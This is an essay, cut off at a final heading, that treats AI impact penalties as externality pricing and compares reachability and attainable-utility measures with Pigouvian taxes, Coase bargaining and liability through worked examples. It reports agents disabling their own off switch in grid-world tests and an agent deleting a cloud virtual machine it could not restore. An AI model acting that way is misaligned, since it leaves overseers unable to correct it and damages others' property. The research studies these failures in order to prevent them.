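# Impact penalties for AI side effects as a form of externality pricing

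## Side effects, externalities and three economic remedies

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings more than some reference course of events would have. Researchers in AI safety developed such penalties in the second half of the 2010s to deal with side effects, the changes an agent causes that are not part of its job. By then, economists had studied a similar problem for nearly a century. A factory that earns money from its product but pays nothing for its smoke will make too much smoke, and the classic remedy is to charge the factory for each unit of it. On this reading, an impact penalty is a price on harm to others, and the questions economists ask about such prices (what to charge for, how much to charge, and what the charge misses) also apply to the design of agents. Some of the economists' answers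 apply too, though fewer than the similarity first suggests.

### Reward and side effects

In machine learning, an agent usually means a system that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. In reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a number, the reward, to what happens at each step, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns a high total. The task reward is the part of that number given for doing the assigned job. Side effects arise because anything the designer leaves out of the reward counts for zero.

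*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since the direct route is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot can also damage the electrical sockets, the walls and other things in the room, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. The paper also gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The present state of the world may already reflect what people want, in which case a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better.

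Real AI agents now have the same problem as the imaginary robot. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a study of language-model agents that work through software tools, reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine during tasks on Microsoft's Azure cloud and could not reverse the deletion. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) still cites the penalties of the late 2010s as the reinforcement-learning approach to avoiding side effects.

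If listing every vase is hopeless, the designer can charge for change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a formula that covers most of the proposals:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from baseline

The designer has three things to choose. The baseline is the state or course of events against which to measure the agent's impact, for instance the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would have been without the robot. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number. The penalty scale, λ, is zero or greater and converts that number into lost reward. (Strictly, the first term in Lindner and colleagues' version is whatever reward the designer has specified, which may already include a few explicit prohibitions.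 "Task reward" is close enough for what follows.)

The formula does not distinguish changes the job requires from accidents, but a suitable scale, λ, can separate them. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explained this with two cases. In the first, an agent is hurrying from one point to another and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but the agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer route. The agent takes the destructive course when the extra task reward from doing so exceeds λ times the extra deviation, so a suitable λ saves the vase and still permits the omelette. A flat rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid the omelette, however much anybody wanted one.

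Prices work in the same way. They deter harm that the agent can easily avoid and allow harm that it has a strong reason to cause. How well they separate the two depends on the task reward, though. If a designer attaches an enormous reward to reaching the far side of the room, that reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking vases on the way.

### When a side effect is an externality

Amodei and colleagues briefly made the connection with economics near the end of their discussion. They wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for what people really care about, which is avoiding negative externalities. If everyone likes a side effect, they wrote, there is no need to avoid it.

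An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone who is not party to it and that the decision-maker does not count. *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* (Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021) formally defines it as a difference between marginal private cost and marginal social cost. Private cost is what the decision-maker bears, social cost also includes what everyone else bears, and "marginal" refers to the cost of one more unit. For a factory, the private cost of another unit of output is materials, fuel and wages, while the social cost also includes the damage its smoke does to the neighbours' laundry.

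The British economist Arthur Pigou founded the economics of externalities with his 1920 book *The Economics of Welfare*. He described a person A who, while providing a paid service to B, incidentally harms others who cannot enforce compensation. His examples include factory smoke, which dirties clothes and rooms and forces people to buy extra artificial light, and a landowner's rabbits that overrun the farm next door. A delivery robot also fits this description. The operator is A, the customer waiting for a parcel is B, and the harm falls on the people who live along the corridor.

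Side effects and externalities overlap but are not the same. If the deleted virtual machine belonged to the person who set the task, its loss was a side effect but not an externality, because it fell on a party to the decision. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, in which its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone the system affects. In the paper's example, a developer's recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network and, in doing so, increases political polarisation. If this dismays the developer, he gave the system too narrow a goal, and the failure is one of direct alignment. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

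An impact penalty could help whether or not the developer is troubled by the side effects. A developer who is dismayed by them has good reason to add a penalty. One who carries on regardless has no reason to, and the economics of externalities is mostly about people in that position.

Not every loss to a bystander belongs in the social cost. Suppose the robot takes business from a bicycle courier. Pigou considered it a "somewhat specious fallacy" to count the losses of those who own the old equipment against an improved method of production. He argued that customers gain what the old producers lose through lower prices. Korinek and Balwit, however, do count falling wages from automation as an externality, of the kind economists call pecuniary because it works through market prices. Whichever view is right, a penalty on change as such does not distinguish the courier's lost trade from a broken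 vase, so the designer has to build the distinction into the deviation measure.

### Tax, bargain and liability

Pigou thought that a contract between two parties could not close the gap between private and social cost, because the harm falls on people outside the contract. He thought the state could close it by taxing activities that harm outsiders and paying bounties for those that benefit them. He pointed to the British petrol duty and motor-car licence, whose proceeds went to the roads that cars wore out. A Pigouvian tax, as economists now use the term, is a charge per unit of a harmful activity, equal to the harm the last unit does to others when the activity is at the best level overall. A factory owner who pays it and cares only about profit will stop where one more unit would do more harm than good. Deryugina and colleagues reproduce a passage in which Pigou claims that a range of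 tax rates would improve on having no tax, and that one rate within the range would have the best effect. A tax can therefore be useful even if its rate is not the best one, as long as it falls within that range.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) attacked the premise that the party to restrain is the one who causes the harm. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because sparing a factory's neighbours hurts the factory, and somebody has to decide which harm matters more. His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land, where the third steer in the herd destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so he keeps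 it only if it is worth more than that. Bargaining thus leads to the same herd size as a perfect tax, without an official having to work out the rate. This assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself thought very unrealistic.

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay the victim afterwards. Coase named it, along with taxes and the exclusion of factories from residential districts, as one of the remedies that economists usually drew from Pigou. Its advantage is that nobody has to set a general figure for the harm in advance, because a court can assess the damage to a particular field. Liability still influences the decision beforehand, since a cattle-raiser who expects a $3 bill for a third steer will weigh adding it just as he would under a tax. But liability is hard to enforce for the harms on Pigou's list, which go uncharged because it is technically difficult to make anyone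 compensate the victims. Legal systems also differ on whether someone who took due care has to pay.

### A delivery robot in an apartment building

A small numerical example helps compare these remedies with an impact penalty. A robot carries parcels through an apartment building and makes x trips an hour. It delivers the most urgent parcels first, so each further trip is worth less than the last, with a marginal value of 10 − x dollars. Every trip also disturbs the residents with noise and a blocked corridor, which costs them 4 dollars. For simplicity, trips are divisible, so the total value of x trips is the area under the line 10 − x, which is 10x − x²/2. The total harm is 4x.

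Suppose first that the robot's reward is only the value of its deliveries. It adds trips until the value of another trip, 10 − x, falls to zero, at ten trips.

- Value: 10 × 10 − 10²/2 = 50
- Harm: 4 × 10 = 40
- Net: 50 − 40 = 10

With a charge of 4 per trip, the robot stops at six trips, when the value of the next trip, 10 − x, has fallen to 4.

- Value: 10 × 6 − 6²/2 = 42
- Harm: 4 × 6 = 24
- Net: 42 − 24 = 18

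The four trips that the robot gives up were worth 8 dollars in all and cost the residents 16, which accounts for the improvement of 8. Six trips is the best number because every trip up to the sixth is worth more than the 4 dollars it costs the residents, and any trip beyond that is worth less. A ban on the robot would reduce both the harm and the net benefit to zero. Under the theory, the best remedy still leaves the residents with 24 dollars' worth of disturbance an hour. Korinek and Balwit likewise argue that the aim for AI systems generally is to take externalities properly into account, and that reducing all of them to zero is not necessarily desirable.

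In the penalty formula, the task reward is the value of the deliveries, the baseline is an hour without trips, the deviation measure counts trips, and λ is 4. Each part has a counterpart in tax theory.

| Part of an impact penalty | Economic counterpart | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Private benefit of the activity | Value of the deliveries, 10x − x²/2 |
| Deviation measure | Tax base: what the tax falls on | Number of trips |
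| Baseline | The point from which the tax starts to count | No trips |
| Penalty scale λ | Tax rate | 4 per trip |
| λ × deviation | Tax bill | 24 at six trips |
| Agent | Taxpayer | The robot |
| Designer | Tax authority | Whoever writes the robot's reward |
| None | Tax revenue | Nobody receives the 24 |

The example leaves out nearly everything that makes the real problem hard. In it, every trip does the same amount of harm, only the robot moves in the corridor, and someone knows that the figure is 4.

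### A penalty is not a payment

The last row of the table shows the plainest difference between the two instruments. A tax on a factory transfers money to the tax authority, whereas subtracting 24 from a robot's reward only lowers a number in a computer. The designer collects no revenue and the residents get no compensation. The next table shows who ends up with what, in dollars an hour, assuming that the operator keeps the whole value of the deliveries and that running the tax or the courts costs nothing.

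| Arrangement | Trips | Operator | Residents | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 50 | −40 | 0 | 10 |
| Impact penalty, λ = 4 | 6 | 42 | −24 | 0 | 18 |
| Tax of 4 a trip | 6 | 18 | −24 | 24 | 18 |
| Liability for all harm | 6 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

All three remedies produce six trips and a total of 18, so they are equally efficient by the usual economic standard. The residents would be right to find that unsatisfying, but the problem is not unique to penalties. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that revenue from an ordinary tax does not automatically reach the people harmed either, unless the law sets it aside for them. Deryugina and colleagues cite economist William Baumol's 1972 result that compensating victims is not optimal at the margin, except through lump sums. The case for paying the residents therefore rests on fairness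 rather than efficiency.

The operator's column matters more for the design of agents. The penalty costs the operator 8 dollars an hour, against 32 for the tax or full liability, yet an operator who cares only about its own income would set λ to zero and keep the 8 dollars. A penalty implements a decision to count the residents' harm but gives nobody a reason to make that decision, whereas a tax or a lawsuit does.

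A second difference favours the designer. A tax authority cannot change the factory owner's desire for profit, only what that desire leads to. Korinek and Balwit observe that economic models typically take an agent's goals as given, while in AI alignment the question is which goals to put into the agent. A designer who knew that each trip costs the residents 4 could write 10x − x²/2 − 4x as the robot's objective. The formula would be the same as before, but calling the last term a tax would add nothing, because the term would be part of a correct description of what the robot is for.

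With that much knowledge, the designer would resemble the building owner in Coase's article more than a tax authority. Coase noted that the owner of a large building can decide how to use all of it, taking into account how each activity affects the others. The owner's administrative decision replaces bargaining between the occupants. A designer does the same by writing both the value of deliveries and the harm from noise into one objective.

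Korinek and Balwit reasonably warn against overstating the contrast. Being able to write an agent's preferences is a real advantage over taxing the agent, but the difference is one of degree. An employer who cannot reprogram an employee's dislike of hard work uses incentives instead, and programmers often have to work around the limits of the software they build on in a similar way. The designer may also convey the intended goal badly, or the system may fail to turn a well-stated goal into the right actions.

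The analogy still holds because designers don't know the ideal reward. Lindner and colleagues split that reward into one part for the task and another for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and they describe the penalty on change as a coarse approximation to the second part. The penalty works to the extent that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and it goes wrong because some changes are neutral or welcome. Tax authorities have a similar problem. The ideal tax rate is the marginal external cost, and Faivre and Cen list the difficulty of estimating that cost among the standard objections to corrective taxes.

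The designer probably knows less than the authority does. An authority that taxes smoke knows that smoke is the problem, but not how much to tax it. The designer of a robot that will work in many buildings doesn't know all the harms it could cause either. Both penalize something they can measure and hope that it tracks the harm. According to Faivre and Cen, when it does not, harmful activity is penalized too little or useful activity is penalized for harm it did not cause.

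Externalities are easier to price when the harm is visible. *LOPT* (2023) trained a Pigouvian tax and used it to shape the rewards of several agents learning together in simulated social dilemmas. The harmed parties were themselves agents with numerical rewards, so their losses could be read directly from the simulation. No such record exists for people who live along a corridor.

### Taxing the agent and taxing the company

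The phrase "AI tax" usually refers to a tax on companies, like those Faivre and Cen discuss, rather than to an impact penalty. The tax base might be electricity, water, computing power, the volume of text a model processes, or profit, and the taxpayer might be the developer of a system, the business that deploys it or the owner of a data centre. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first tax in the United States tied directly to the electricity use of data centres. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to correct harmful behaviour, and they would also use the revenue to spread the gains and losses from AI more evenly and to pay for oversight. They note that a company may pass the cost of a tax on to its customers, whereas the robot cannot pass on its impact penalty.

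A tax on a company changes what its AI system does only if it changes what people at the company decide to build. An impact penalty, once they include it, acts on the system's choices directly. The two can therefore work together. If the city charges the operator 4 dollars for every trip, the operator's profit is highest at six trips an hour, and an operator who would have left λ at zero now has a reason to set it to 4. But the tax has to fall on the right thing. A tax on the robot's electricity would give the operator a reason to buy a more efficient motor, which might be just as loud.

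## Choosing what to charge for

The charge of 4 dollars a trip worked in the apartment building because every trip did the same harm and the robot had no quieter way of making one. Designers usually can't rely on that, so they have to choose the deviation measure as carefully as a tax authority chooses a tax base. A factory owner who pays a tax on coal will burn less of it, but the neighbours benefit only if burning less coal produces less smoke.

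### Three measures of impact

The best-known measures are based on what the agent could still do after it has acted. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, which describes how easily the agent can get from state x of the world to state y:

R(x; y) = highest expected value of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the agent's best plan takes to reach the state, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is just below 1, a state that takes longer to reach counts for less. When γ equals 1, only the chance of ever reaching it matters, so a penalty based on R applies to permanent changes but not to delays.

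The simplest measure, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

unreachability = 1 − R(current; baseline)

Relative reachability looks at every state s, including the baseline. It takes the loss of reachability in each case, counts gains as zero, and averages:

relative reachability = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are goals that nobody has asked the agent to pursue. If V(x; g) is the most reward the agent could earn from state x by pursuing goal g, the measure is

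AUP = average over g of |V(baseline; g) − V(current; g)|

The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count. (Turner and colleagues' own version compares an action with doing nothing, adds up the differences and divides by a normalising term, which matters for the choice of λ.)

Krakovna and colleagues work out relative reachability for a room with two vases, and the same room can illustrate all three measures. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Nobody can mend a vase, and γ is 1. In the baseline state, both vases are whole and the agent can reach all four states. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only two states, the current one and the one with both broken.

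- Unreachability: 1 − 0 = 1
- Relative reachability: (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1/2
- AUP, with one goal for each vase that pays 1 if the vase ends up whole: (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. The penalty in that version can be estimated roughly by treating a goal's value as the reward of the best state the agent can still reach. On average, the best of four random numbers is 4/5, the best of two is 2/3, and a single one is 1/2. The first breakage reduces the reachable states from four to two, so its penalty is 4/5 − 2/3, or about 0.13.

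| Deviation measure | One vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| AUP, one goal per vase | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUP, random goals | 0.13 | 0.30 |

Under unreachability, breaking a second vase adds no penalty. Under relative reachability, it adds half as much as breaking the first, because each breakage halves the number of states the agent can still reach. The tenth breakage adds only about a thousandth, so a robot that has already knocked over nine vases has little reason to spare the rest. Random goals have the opposite fault in this simple model. In a room with ten vases, the first breakage adds about a thousandth and the last adds a sixth. Only the version with one goal per vase penalizes each breakage equally, and it does so because the designer knew that vases mattered.

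### A flat fee in the box experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in small grid worlds. The most relevant to the choice of tax base is the Box world, where an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move.

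The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. It explored less and less over the first 9,000 episodes and not at all in the last 1,000. For each measure, the researchers tried eight values of λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance score, which the agent never received. They averaged over 20 random seeds and scaled the scores so that the safe route got 1 and the corner got 0.

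Unreachability scored 0, the same as no penalty at all, while relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure came close to 1. Unreachability failed because even the safe push is irreversible in the strict sense. The agent can return the box to its place, but the agent then ends up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore incur the maximum charge of 1, and the charge gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. Pigou's two motoring taxes differ in the same way. A petrol duty rises with the distance driven, whereas a licence fee stays the same however far the driver goes.

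The researchers used the hidden score to choose λ, which gave every measure its best chance, and unreachability still failed. The near-perfect scores of the other two are somewhat flattering, since nobody designing a household robot has such a score to tune against. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a cruder example, in which an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its actions reversible loses the same bonus whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. If the task is to make an omelette, the agent loses the bonus when it breaks the first egg, and after that the bonus gives it no reason to avoid starting a fire.

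### What a proxy costs

A charge based on the size of a change may not reflect how harmful the change is. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to production. The designer adds a penalty on the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Some of the reactions that make the product release harmless oxygen, while others release poison. The penalty is the same for a tonne of either, so the system has a reason to prefer a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless waste.

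No λ fixes this, as an invented example shows. Suppose one reaction yields $100 of product an hour with 1 tonne of toxic waste, and another yields $100 with 10 tonnes of oxygen. The system values the first at 100 − λ and the second at 100 − 10λ, so it chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 100 and shuts the plant down above that. The penalty can even be worse than no penalty. If the oxygen reaction yielded $109, a system with no penalty would choose it, but any λ between 1 and 100 would make the system choose the toxic reaction instead. Pigou's claim that a range of tax rates improves on no tax assumes that the harm falls when the taxed activity does, but here the harm rises.

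A milder mismatch between the charge and the harm also reduces the net benefit. Suppose the delivery robot can drive slowly, which costs the operator 1 dollar a trip in late parcels and cuts the residents' harm from 4 dollars to 1. If the charge is fixed at 4 dollars a trip, driving slowly doesn't reduce it, so the robot keeps its speed, makes six trips and produces a net benefit of 18 dollars, as before. If the charge equals the actual disturbance, a slow trip costs 2 dollars, 1 for late parcels and 1 for the charge, so the robot slows down and makes eight trips.

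- Value: 10 × 8 − 8²/2 = 48
- Late parcels: 8
- Harm: 8
- Net: 48 − 8 − 8 = 32

No charge on trips can recover the missing 14 dollars, because none of them makes it worthwhile to slow down.

A proxy can also charge for units that do no harm. Suppose now that the robot has only one speed, and that a trip costs the residents 8 dollars when they are at home and nothing when they are out. They are out half the time, so the 4 dollars is an average. The best single charge is still 4 dollars, which leads to six trips an hour and an average net benefit of 18 dollars an hour. A charge that matched the harm would lead to two trips an hour when the residents are at home, for a net benefit of 2 dollars, and ten when they are out, for a net benefit of 50 dollars. The average would be 26 dollars an hour.

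A proxy can still be the right choice. In the first variation, the designer should fit the robot with a noise meter if the meter costs less than 14 dollars an hour to run, and otherwise keep counting trips. Tax authorities face the same choice, and they tax fuel because they cannot put a gauge on every exhaust pipe. The chemical plant is different because a designer who knew only the waste's weight would do better to charge nothing for it or to keep the plant shut.

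### Why AUP charges for gains

Some side effects are welcome. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant's system discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. They argue that it should do so, but a penalty on impact discourages it. Pigou would have paid a bounty. Relative reachability neither rewards nor penalizes an agent for making states easier to reach, while AUP penalizes the improvement as if it were damage. That looks perverse, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice seems confusing at first, but their reason for it has to do with switching the agent off.

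The researchers tested AUP in five grid worlds, each with a possible side effect that the reward left out. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, stop a pallet on its way to a person, return a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, or disable its own off switch. It had at most 20 steps, and at each one it could move in one of four directions or do nothing. It earned 1 for completing the task, and a score it never saw also subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect. The researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, set λ to 0.67, and gave the main AUP agent a perfect model of the world, which it used to look nine steps ahead. In a test with the crate, as few as five random goals prevented the side effect, which supports their view that very different goals tend to depend on the same things.

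In the off-switch world, called Correction, penalizing all changes leads to different behavior from penalizing only losses. If the agent does not disable the switch within two steps, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal. The best outcome is therefore an unfinished task and an intact switch. AUP achieved the best outcome in Correction and in the other four worlds. A variant that penalized only losses did as well in those four but disabled the switch in Correction. Relative reachability, which also penalizes only losses, disabled it too.

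An agent that is off cannot pursue any goal, so disabling the off-switch raises the value of almost every auxiliary goal compared with doing nothing and being shut down. A charge on losses alone is therefore zero, while a charge on all changes is large. But the charge on all changes is large only if the comparison looks far enough ahead. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a charge of 1. A comparison with actually being shut down gives a charge of about 250. The model-free version of AUP made only the one-step comparison, and it failed Correction.

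Krakovna and colleagues found the same split in a similar environment when the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. They report that this result did not hold in another off-switch environment, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues. The advantage of penalizing gains as well as losses therefore depends partly on how the designer represents being switched off.

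Penalizing all differences also has a drawback. Suppose boxes block a stairwell in the apartment building, and clearing them would be worth 5 dollars to the residents and would give the robot a shortcut. With Pigou's bounty, the robot would clear them whenever the effort was worth less than 5 dollars plus the value of the shortcut. With a charge on losses alone, it would clear them if the shortcut was worth the effort. AUP charges the robot for the shortcut, because the shortcut improves its ability to pursue other goals, and with a high enough λ the robot leaves the boxes where they are. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty on all differences can impede desirable change more than a penalty on decreases.

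Charging for gains in ability can be reconciled with Pigou. Disabling an off switch harms the people who may need to use it, but that harm does not appear as a loss in the agent's own abilities. A charge on gains covers it, but also taxes harmless gains such as clearing a stairwell. A designer could instead charge only for losses and forbid the agent to touch the switch. But the agent may have other ways to avoid correction, like the factory robot that hides in Turner and colleagues' example, and the list of forbidden evasions could become as long as the list of vases the agent must not break.

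### A rival's lost custom

The bicycle courier who loses business to the robot illustrates the opposite problem, because his loss is real but an efficient price leaves it out. Suppose the courier charges $6 for a delivery that costs him $4 in time and effort. The robot's operator charges $5 for the same delivery, which costs the operator $3.50 and disturbs no one.

- Courier: loses 2
- Customer: gains 1
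- Operator: gains 1.50
- Total: 1 + 1.50 − 2 = 0.50

The total equals the saving in delivery cost, 4 − 3.50 = 0.50 dollars. The courier's loss is a pecuniary externality, and the customer and the operator together gain the amount the courier loses plus the saving. If the robot had to pay 2 dollars for the courier's loss, it would give up a delivery worth 1.50 to its operator, and the saving would disappear. Noise is different because nobody gains the sleep a resident loses.

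The calculation assumes that markets otherwise work well and that a dollar matters equally to everyone. If the courier cannot find other work, he loses more than his margin on one delivery. Even so, a charge on each delivery helps him only by keeping the more expensive method in use, while direct compensation would help him and keep the saving.

### Charging for other people's losses

The measures described so far mostly miss the harm in the apartment building. When the robot passes a sleeping resident, it makes noise and blocks the corridor for a minute, but afterwards it can do everything it could do before. Relative reachability with γ at 1 therefore does not penalize the trip, unless the designer has included the resident's sleep in the robot's description of the world. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*,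 give the example of an autonomous car that drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes pedestrians. They list severity and reversibility as separate properties of a side effect. The pedestrians will dry and the car loses no abilities, but the pedestrians still have a legitimate complaint.

The gap follows from the purpose of these measures. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to perform other tasks in the same place later. Someone who breaks a vase, for example, can no longer put flowers in it. They reward the agent for keeping such tasks achievable, and in a world without chance events this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. An owner has good reason to want the penalty, but the loss of the agent's future usefulness is a private cost to the owner. Harm to bystanders counts only if it also limits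 what the agent can do.

The obvious alternative is to charge for the bystanders' losses themselves. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, leave the agent's reward unchanged during the task and add a term when it finishes:

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected value of the final state to others

A value function gives, for each state of the world, how well somebody can expect to do from there. The agent receives a set of possible value functions with a probability for each, because it may not know who will come next or what they will want. The researchers call the two weights, α₁ and α₂, caring coefficients. If both are 1 and the values are in dollars, the added term is close to Pigou's complete scheme, with a charge for harm and a bounty for help.

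One of their experiments illustrates the weights. Two agents in a grid world must each build a box, but the factory has only one key. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and the second agent receives a large penalty if it cannot get the key. The second agent follows a fixed rule, while the first learns what to do. In this version both act at the same time, so the first agent receives a share of the second's reward as they act.

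| Weight on the second agent, α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent puts almost no weight on the second agent's losses, it leaves with the key. It would lose 1 by returning the key and save the second agent 90, so a weight of 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, it lets the second agent go first, losing 8 to save the other 8. This moves the wait from one agent to the other without improving the total. Too much weight can also be wasteful. In another test, a neighbour loses 20 whenever someone walks through his garden. The agent walks around the garden when its weight on the neighbour is 1, but at a weight of 10 it spends 50 on a fence to keep a third agent out.

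In a shared-kitchen setting, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022, the conference version of *Be Considerate*) compared this approach with one that used the same formula but judged the final state by what the acting agent itself could do next. When both cooks had the same abilities, the two approaches worked equally well, while an agent with no added term left the fridge open and ruined the food. When the cooks' abilities differed, counting the next cook's abilities sometimes prevented harm better.

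The researchers also propose a version that penalizes losses to others but gives no credit for gains, which is closer to an impact penalty. The courier example shows a drawback of this version. If a dollar counts equally for everyone, the full version adds 1.50 for the operator, 1 for the customer and −2 for the courier. The total is 0.50, so the robot makes the delivery. The loss-only version leaves out the customer's 1, which brings the total to −0.50, so the robot refuses. A designer who measures welfare can therefore include pecuniary effects, as long as the calculation also counts the winners' gains.

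### Does measuring welfare bring back the specification problem?

Designers turned to impact measures because they could not write down everything people care about, and a welfare measure seems to require that. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues largely concede this. They did not try to solve how to obtain realistic value functions, though they suggest observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as ways to do so. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so a weight of 1 may not mean equal treatment. They warn that if the value functions are wrong, designers may believe a policy protects people's wellbeing when it does not.

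Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried to avoid specifying other people's values by using the agent's own instead. Their method, Empathic DQN, constructs an imaginary state in which the agent and somebody else have swapped places, and uses the agent's learned values to estimate how good that state would be. It then combines this estimate with the value of the agent's real position, using a selfishness weight between 0 and 1.

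They tested it in two grid worlds, with five runs for each setting, and did not tell the robot what the other agent in each world wanted or needed. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and either can injure the other in a collision. A fully selfish robot injures the cat more often, which removes the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learn more slowly but eventually survive without hurting the cat. In the second world, a robot and a person collect batteries, and each additional battery is worth less to its owner. A selfishness of 0.5 gives the most equal division.

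Both results depend on the robot and its neighbour wanting similar things. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not, and that learning which rewards apply to which agents is an unsolved problem. They also wrote the place-swapping step by hand, and it worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. In the apartment building, a delivery robot that imagined itself in a resident's place might learn that a blocked corridor is a nuisance, because it has been delayed in corridors, but it wouldn't learn that noise at three in the morning is a nuisance, because it doesn't sleep.

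The specification objection therefore counts against both methods. *Be Considerate* requires the missing information as an input, and Empathic DQN uses a substitute that is wrong wherever people differ from the robot. But the objection is a weaker argument for going back to measures of change than it looks, because those measures also assign values. Relative reachability weights every state equally, and the penalty at the chemical plant weights every tonne equally. Nobody chose these valuations because they seemed right. AUP allows better ones, since a designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but Lindner and colleagues observe that such goals are also easy to misspecify. They regard how to specify the value of side effects as an open question.

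A penalty based on partial information about welfare may work better than one based on none. The chemical plant needs only a rough ranking of its waste products. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent receives feedback on its side effects, learns a penalty in proportion to their severity, and then reduces them while keeping any loss in task performance within a set limit. In the apartment building, the feedback could be the residents' complaints. But somebody has to suffer the noise, or at least foresee it, before the robot can learn to avoid it. The survey also warns that feedback can be expensive, biased or late, and that the method is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it puts the task ahead of avoiding side effects.

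Another compromise is to charge for what other people can no longer do, without measuring how much they mind. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by their effect on the agency of others and compute plans that minimise them. A designer can find out whether a resident can still get to the lift more easily than what reaching it is worth to her. But a count of lost abilities treats a locked broom cupboard the same as a locked front door, so the designer still needs to weight the abilities.

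### Language-model agents

These measures are hard to apply to a language-model agent that works with files, accounts and email. Exact relative reachability requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues consider intractable in anything more complex than a grid world. Unreachability is simpler but would be useless. Nobody can unsend an email, and much software logs every action, so the agent would incur the maximum penalty almost from the start, and deleting a virtual machine, as GPT-5 did on Azure, would not increase it.

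Such agents also affect people by changing what they know. For example, an assistant that reschedules a meeting without telling anyone mainly makes other people's beliefs false. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends an existing reinforcement-learning method to also avoid some such effects in certain cases, and describes the general problem as an important challenge.

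Recent observations of how agents treat others do not provide an adequate tax base. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) examines 120 records of agents facing mounting difficulties and codes each for nine patterns, including attention to other people and coordination with them. Both became more common as the difficulties accumulated. The codes record whether a pattern appears, not whether it was appropriate, so an agent that disturbed people needlessly could still be coded as attending to them. The study also found that the actions agents proposed and the assessments they gave when prompted showed different aspects of their behaviour. A designer who based a penalty on what an agent writes about other people would therefore be charging for something different from what it proposes to do to them.

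## Choosing the baseline

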